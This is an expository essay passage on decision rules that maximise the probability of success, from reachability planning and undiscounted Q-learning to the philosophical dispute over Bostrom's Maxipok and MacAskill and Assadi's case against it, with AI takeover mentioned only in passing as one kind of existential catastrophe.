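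A different use of samples is to insist that the decision work in every one of them, which avoids the yes-or-no variables. For a convex problem with 200 quantities to choose, a rule that Nemirovski and Shapiro quote requires 285,063 samples to be 99% sure that the decision will fail with probability at most 0.01. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) states a simpler rule,

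$$N\;\ge\;\frac{2}{\alpha}\Big(\ln\frac1\beta+m\Big)$$

where α is the acceptable probability of failure, β the acceptable chance of a misleading sample and m the number of quantities to choose. It brings the figure down to about 41,000. But the method has no answer when no decision works in all the samples, which is what the dinner host would find after drawing a few dozen worlds.

### Reaching a goal step by step

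Many agents choose an action, see what happens and then choose again. Let V(s) be the highest probability of reaching the goal from state s. It is 1 at the goal and 0 at a dead end, from which the goal is out of reach. In any other state,

$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. A planner can start with the goal and the dead ends and work backwards. The equation for minimising expected cost is almost the same, except that it adds the cost of each action and takes a minimum. When the states are few enough to list, the two problems therefore take similar amounts of work.

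Maximising the probability of reaching a goal and minimising the expected cost of reaching it don't always have the same solutions. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) gives two small examples. In one, an agent chooses once between an action that reaches the goal with probability 1/2 and one that reaches it with probability 3/4. If the action fails, the agent ends up in a dead end. The agent should obviously choose the action with probability 3/4, but the standard problem of minimising expected cost has no solution here because it requires at least one plan that is certain to reach the goal. In the other example, the agent can reach the goal with certainty in one step or in many. Minimising the number of steps selects the short route, while maximising the probability of reaching the goal doesn't favour either route.

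Kolobov and colleagues used cost to break such ties, but a planner still has to decide how to count the cost of failed attempts. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a rule that counts the cost of a failed attempt up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable and the agent stops. Suppose two plans each succeed with probability 0.75. The first costs 4 when it succeeds and 20 when it fails, and the second costs 6 when it succeeds and 2 when it fails. The first plan costs less if only successes are counted, but with failures included it costs 8 on average and the second costs 5. There seems to be little reason for the agent to ignore the cost of failures unless someone else bears it.

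Loops can also lead to wrong values. If an agent can wait in state s forever, the equation for V(s) holds even if the planner has wrongly set V(s) to 1, because waiting leads from s back to s. Planners can avoid this by merging all the states an agent could move among forever into a single state.

An agent that doesn't know the probabilities can learn by trial and error. *Q-learning*, a standard method, keeps a number for each pair of state and action and adjusts it after every attempt. It normally *discounts* the future, so reaching the goal after k steps is worth γ<sup>k</sup>, where γ is a little below 1. Discounting can select a plan that is less likely to reach the goal. With γ = 0.9, a route that always reaches the goal in ten steps is worth only 0.35, while a gamble that reaches it in one step half the time is worth 0.45.

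Chang and Bansal removed the discount. The usual proof that Q-learning finds the best plan depends on discounting, so they based a new proof on the expected time until an attempt ends, which is finite once the loops are gone. They tested the method on nine standard problems. It got within 0.01 of the correct probability on all nine, and on six it used no more than 215 samples. An earlier method, which first estimates all the transition probabilities, got within 0.01 on only two problems, using 28 million and 930 million samples.

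Much of the improvement came from the order of the updates. When the program waited until the end of each attempt and then worked backwards from the result, it could use a success to update every earlier state in a single pass. When it updated after each step instead, it had still not solved one problem, with a goal 76 steps away, after 280 million samples.

The most striking figures come from the easiest problems. In the six problems that needed so few samples, the best plan was certain to succeed. The proof that one successful attempt can be enough applies only when every possible ending is a success, which makes all plans equally good. In another problem the correct probability was 0.00002, so the initial guess of 0 was already within 0.01. The remaining two problems, with probabilities of 0.551 and 0.5, are better tests, and they took about 10,000 and 10 million samples respectively.

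Further requirements make goal-directed planning harder, although a rule that applies at every step, such as never entering the river, is simple to include because the planner can treat any breach as a dead end. In general, planning is harder when results multiply than when they add. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025) solves a version of the shortest-path problem in which rewards multiply, but guarantees only that the computer won't need too much memory, whereas the ordinary version also has a guarantee on running time.

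A requirement on a total makes the computation harder because the best choice can depend on the total so far. A driver who wants the shortest average journey can choose each turning by looking only at the current junction, because the minutes already spent don't affect which way is quickest from there. But a driver who wants the best chance of arriving within 30 minutes also has to consider the time left. The main road may be the safer choice with 20 minutes left, while a risky short cut may be the only way to arrive on time with 5. If the driver counts in whole minutes, the planner has to compute up to 31 values for each junction instead of one.

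## A current dispute: maximising the chance of an acceptable future for humanity

Success is much harder to define for a decision that might affect everyone who will ever live than for a driver trying to arrive on time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has nevertheless proposed a version of the probability criterion for such decisions, called *Maxipok*. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

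An *existential catastrophe* is the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Permanent totalitarian rule over the world would count, even if nobody died. Avoiding such catastrophes is the only constraint, so how good the future is otherwise doesn't affect the ranking of decisions. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that this is a mistake.

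### Why Bostrom puts catastrophe first

Bostrom's argument depends on how long the future could be. Suppose civilisation could last a billion years, all equally good. One more good year would increase the total by a billionth, while reducing the risk of losing everything by one percentage point would be worth ten million years. Bostrom concluded that for a utilitarian who adds up everyone's wellbeing and is neutral about risk, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

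Nick Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, accepts that the long-term future matters most but denies that preventing catastrophes must be the best way to improve it. Smaller changes can also last. The framers of the US Constitution could easily have written a different document, and it has been hard to change ever since. Losing the whole future would be worse than having slightly worse institutions, but this is only weak evidence about where to direct effort, which also depends on how many people are already working on each problem and how much more they could achieve.

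In a reply that appears with Beckstead's essay, Bostrom says that the concept of existential catastrophe already covers many of these lasting changes, because it includes getting stuck for ever in a "radically suboptimal state". He says the concept works best if the likely futures fall into two groups, very good and very bad. If they are spread out between the extremes, people need "a more complicated calculation". He gives two reasons for expecting two groups: extinction is close to all-or-nothing, and many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible course.

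### A safer world that is worth less

MacAskill and Assadi compare each action x with a baseline b, in which the agent wastes the time or money it controls. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if there is no catastrophe. The improvement over the baseline is

$$\Delta EV_x=(P_x-P_b)\,K_b+P_x\,(K_x-K_b)$$

They call the first part the action's *existential impact* and the second its *trajectory impact*. This is the earlier formula for the difference between two decisions, without the part for failures, because here every catastrophe is worth 0.

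In their main example, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. Governments can form a strong world government, which would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also bring permanent authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make the future 5% less valuable at all times.

If survival without the world government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without it and 0.95 with it. The government's existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and its trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, for a total of −0.04. Under Maxipok, the governments should still form the world government. Forming it would increase expected value only if it removed a risk of more than 5%, or reduced the value of the future by less than 1%.

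These figures are invented, so the example proves that the rule can go wrong but not that it often does. MacAskill and Assadi therefore restate Maxipok as the claim that, in the real decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best on overall impact is close to near-best on existential impact. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

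Suppose a foundation can pay for either vaccines, which raise P from 0.8 to 0.9, or better institutions, which raise K from 1 to 1.2. The vaccines have an overall impact of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the institutions have an overall impact of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The institutions are the better choice but have no existential impact. A single decision like this would make the restated claim false if its stakes were high enough.

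### Near-best or near-worthless

The claim would hold if surviving civilisations could differ only slightly in value, a condition MacAskill and Assadi call *Dichotomy*. It requires that, whatever anyone does, almost all the probability lies in two clusters of futures, one with little or no value and one with very high value.

The high-value cluster has to be extremely narrow if people can change the risk only slightly. Suppose its futures are worth between 0.98 and 1. A world government that moved civilisation from the top of this range to the bottom would lose 0.02 in value, twice what it would gain by removing a 1% risk of extinction. If it removed a 10% risk, it would gain about five times what it lost. As with the earlier penalties for failure, the differences between successes have to be compared with the gap between success and failure multiplied by the change in probability.

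MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to believe in Dichotomy. One is Bostrom's suggestion that good civilisations converge, so that perhaps any society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%.

Economic reasoning gives this some support. Suppose people get less and less from each extra dollar they spend on themselves, but value every dollar spent on doing good equally. If someone's utility is 2√x + 0.01y, where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on good causes, they will spend the first $10,000 on themselves and the rest on good causes. With $20,000 they give away half, and with $1 million they give away 99%. If future people are extremely rich, even a weak wish to do good could lead them to spend most of their resources on it.

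But wealth doesn't guarantee that people will want the right things. Someone might want to own as many star systems as possible. If many people each want to be the richest, their competition could absorb any amount of wealth. People who sincerely want to do good may be wrong about what is good, and build endless temples to their god. An immortal dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or avoid any argument that could change their mind. MacAskill and Assadi's case is convincing here, because convergence has to overcome all these obstacles in nearly every surviving future.

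Another reason to believe in Dichotomy is that there may be a limit to how good the future can be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a utopia of a hundred billion very happy people, with no war and little suffering. By their own common-sense intuitions, no future is good enough to justify giving up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of extinction.

One way to represent such a limit is to apply a function like tanh, which levels off at 1, to the world's total wellbeing. Suppose today's total is 0.1, which has a value of about 0.10. A total of 2 would have a value of 0.96, and a total of 20 almost exactly 1, so all large, happy civilisations would be nearly equally good. This conclusion depends on how wellbeing is scaled. If today's total were 2, the world would already be close to the limit, and there would be little to gain by protecting its future. If a typical good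 future had a total of only 0.5, its value would be 0.46, and better futures could still be worth twice as much.

The limit also makes the value of present actions depend on the wellbeing of ancient societies and distant aliens, which counts towards the total. If that total is already enormous, humanity can change it only slightly. The utility curve is almost straight over such a small range, so the agent should act much as if there were no limit.

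Suffering causes a worse problem. MacAskill and Assadi find it plausible that a hell with ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, in which case value has an upper limit but no lower one. About 10<sup>22</sup> star systems are within reach. If a utopia around one star is already close to the best possible future, a civilisation that filled all those systems with suffering would be more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the best future is good. Anyone who gave such a future more than about a 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> chance would have to conclude that human survival is bad on average, which does not support a rule for preventing extinction.

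The remaining defence assumes that the best uses of resources are vastly better than the others. If so, a civilisation that devotes itself to anything else has a future worth almost nothing compared with one that devotes itself to the best use. MacAskill and Assadi make this precise by asking whether the best uses are on average more than a thousand times as good as the other valuable uses that are likely to occur.

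Most possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that isn't good evidence that the likely ones are. Most ways of arranging metal don't make a working car, yet General Motors makes working cars. Evidence from human experience is mixed on whether the most intense experiences are far more intense than the rest. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's perception of light, sound and weight rises only with the logarithm of the physical intensity, and pleasure may do the same.

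MacAskill and Assadi also offer a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is slightly less than a thousandth of ten years. Someone who prefers the ten good years therefore doesn't seem to think that the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have had. Their preference may reflect a failure of imagination, and beings that evolution didn't shape could perhaps feel much greater joy than humans can. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

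### Dividing the universe

Even a thousandfold difference wouldn't be enough to make Dichotomy true if different groups controlled different parts of space. Suppose 30% of resources belong to groups that use them in the best way, and the rest are worth a thousandth as much per unit. The future is then worth about 0.3 of the maximum, which is in neither cluster.

An action that raised those groups' share from 30% to 31% would increase the value of survival by about 0.01, which gives a trajectory impact of about 0.0099 when the chance of survival is 0.99. Removing the remaining 1% risk of extinction would add only 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. Someone following Maxipok would have no reason to compare these two gains, although the figures don't show that the share is easier to change than the risk.

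Dividing space among very many groups could instead make surviving futures nearly equal in value. If a million groups each had an independent 0.3 chance of using their resources well, the total share used well would almost certainly be between 29.8% and 30.2%. But Dichotomy has to hold whatever anyone does, and if better moral education today raised every group's chance to 0.31, the total would be close to 31% instead. Groups that inherit their values from the same few societies also wouldn't be independent.

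MacAskill and Assadi add that anyone uncertain about Dichotomy should act as if it were false, unless futures matter much more if it is true. Suppose someone is 80% confident that a world government would not change the value of survival, and 20% confident that it would reduce that value by 5%. The expected reduction is 1%, which exactly cancels the benefit of removing a 1% risk. So even in MacAskill and Assadi's example, a person must be more than 80% confident in Dichotomy to prefer the world government, if survival is worth the same on both views.

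A defender could say that survival is worth more on the view that the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than the rest than it is on the other view, because the best futures would be far better. MacAskill and Assadi reply that someone who gives some credence to a ratio of a thousand should also give some to a hundred thousand, and to ten million. If credence falls tenfold each time the ratio rises a hundredfold, each view contributes ten times as much to the expected value as the one before. The total is then infinite, and the most extreme views determine every choice.

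### What would last

Maxipok might still be right if nothing except a catastrophe has a lasting effect. Empires and ideologies come and go, so perhaps a better constitution today will make no difference in a million years. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this argument would support a narrower rule, to maximise the probability that civilisation survives. It wouldn't support preventing an AI takeover, because a civilisation run by AI systems could survive even if humanity didn't.

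They also think that values, institutions or divisions of power are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. One of their reasons is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities across most tasks. A government could have AGI systems enforce its constitution. These systems could copy themselves, keep backups in many places and check their goals against the original version, so the constitution might never lapse. The other is space settlement. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, the first division of space could last indefinitely.

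Short-lived power could then have permanent effects. A dictator who is secure for only ten years might use that time to arrange another twenty years in power, and develop AGI during those twenty. MacAskill and Assadi therefore recommend spreading control of AGI among several countries and companies, and delaying irreversible decisions, for example with treaties that expire unless governments renew them.

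Michelle Hutchinson is less sure in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). She has a strong intuition that the effects of most actions fade, often within years, whereas extinction is clearly permanent. AGI might keep a dictator alive for ever, but new technology has overturned established powers before. She now gives somewhat more weight than before to risks that wouldn't cause extinction.

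Preventing extinction once may not have a permanent effect either. If the risk were 1% in every century, civilisation would last another 99 centuries on average, and removing this century's risk would add one more. The benefit is enormous only if the risk later falls close to zero. In a comment on Hutchinson's essay, Ben Millwood notes that people usually expect space settlement to lower the risk this far, but settlement might make ideas and social structures permanent too.

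In another comment, MacAskill estimates a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars. He thinks an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation is more than 50% likely, though less likely if its effects must also be predictable. These estimates don't show which problem deserves more effort. A 50% chance of losing 2% of the future's value has the same expected loss as a 1% chance of losing all of it, and people may be better at preventing one than the other. The lower figure is also not an estimate of existential risk, because it leaves out AI takeovers, which could be existential catastrophes if the AI systems went on to build a worthless civilisation.

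### Moving the threshold

The dispute depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, is sympathetic to a weaker version of Dichotomy, which says that most permanent changes that would predictably move humanity away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could otherwise have been. Permanent bad values would then usually count as existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok would already involve trying to prevent them. Cotton-Barratt accepts some exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't.

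He also thinks it is a "type error" to call Maxipok false. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, so the test is how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules people might follow. Proving that better actions sometimes exist doesn't show how to find them. Maxipok has a practical advantage because rival governments that disagree about the ideal society may still agree not to end the world.

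This is a good defence of Maxipok as a rough guide, but it doesn't cover the world government. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of MacAskill and Assadi's argument, describes existential catastrophes as making the future about as bad as extinction would, and a 5% loss is far less bad than that. To reject the world government, Maxipok would need a much higher threshold for an acceptable future, which would lead to mistakes elsewhere. For example, it would then reject the same government even if the alternative were a 50% risk of extinction instead of 1%.

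| Rule | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| An OK future is worth at least 0.9 | Form the government | Form the government |
| An OK future is worth at least 0.96 | Don't | Don't |
| Maximise expected value | Don't (0.99 against 0.95) | Form the government (0.95 against 0.5) |

No fixed threshold gives the right answer in both cases. With a threshold of 0.95 or lower, the government is certain to succeed and every alternative is riskier. If the threshold is any higher, the government is certain to fail, so even a small chance of surviving without it is better.

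People could choose a different threshold for each decision, but they would have to work out the expected values first to know which one to use. A threshold equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 would also work, but as before, that is another way of maximising expected value. Bostrom anticipated this in his reply to Beckstead, where he wrote that one can make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until it amounts only to "maximize expected good" and has reached "perfect sterility".

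Broadening the definition of catastrophe has a similar drawback. Charlie Guthmann, commenting on Hutchinson's essay, calls reducing existential risk "almost tautologically positive to the point of uselessness", but doubts whether reducing extinction risk is good on average. MacAskill complains that the term "existential risk" blurs two different ways of affecting the future, and that people mistakenly treat an existential risk of 20% as an 80% chance of survival. If permanent bad government counts as a catastrophe, a single probability of catastrophe no longer distinguishes policies that prevent extinction from those that prevent bad government.

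MacAskill and Assadi suggest concentrating on *grand challenges*, events for which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. People would use this threshold to choose which problems to work on, not how to respond to each one, so they wouldn't repeat the mistake about the world government that comes from following Maxipok. But they would still have to estimate how much a decision would change the value of the whole future, which is harder than judging whether it makes a catastrophe less likely.

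A reader of Forethought's summary objects that nobody knows whether slowing AI development would reduce existential risk more than pressing ahead and trying to make AI safe before someone less careful builds it. This uncertainty is as much a problem for maximising expected value as for Maxipok, because both depend on the same probability of catastrophe.
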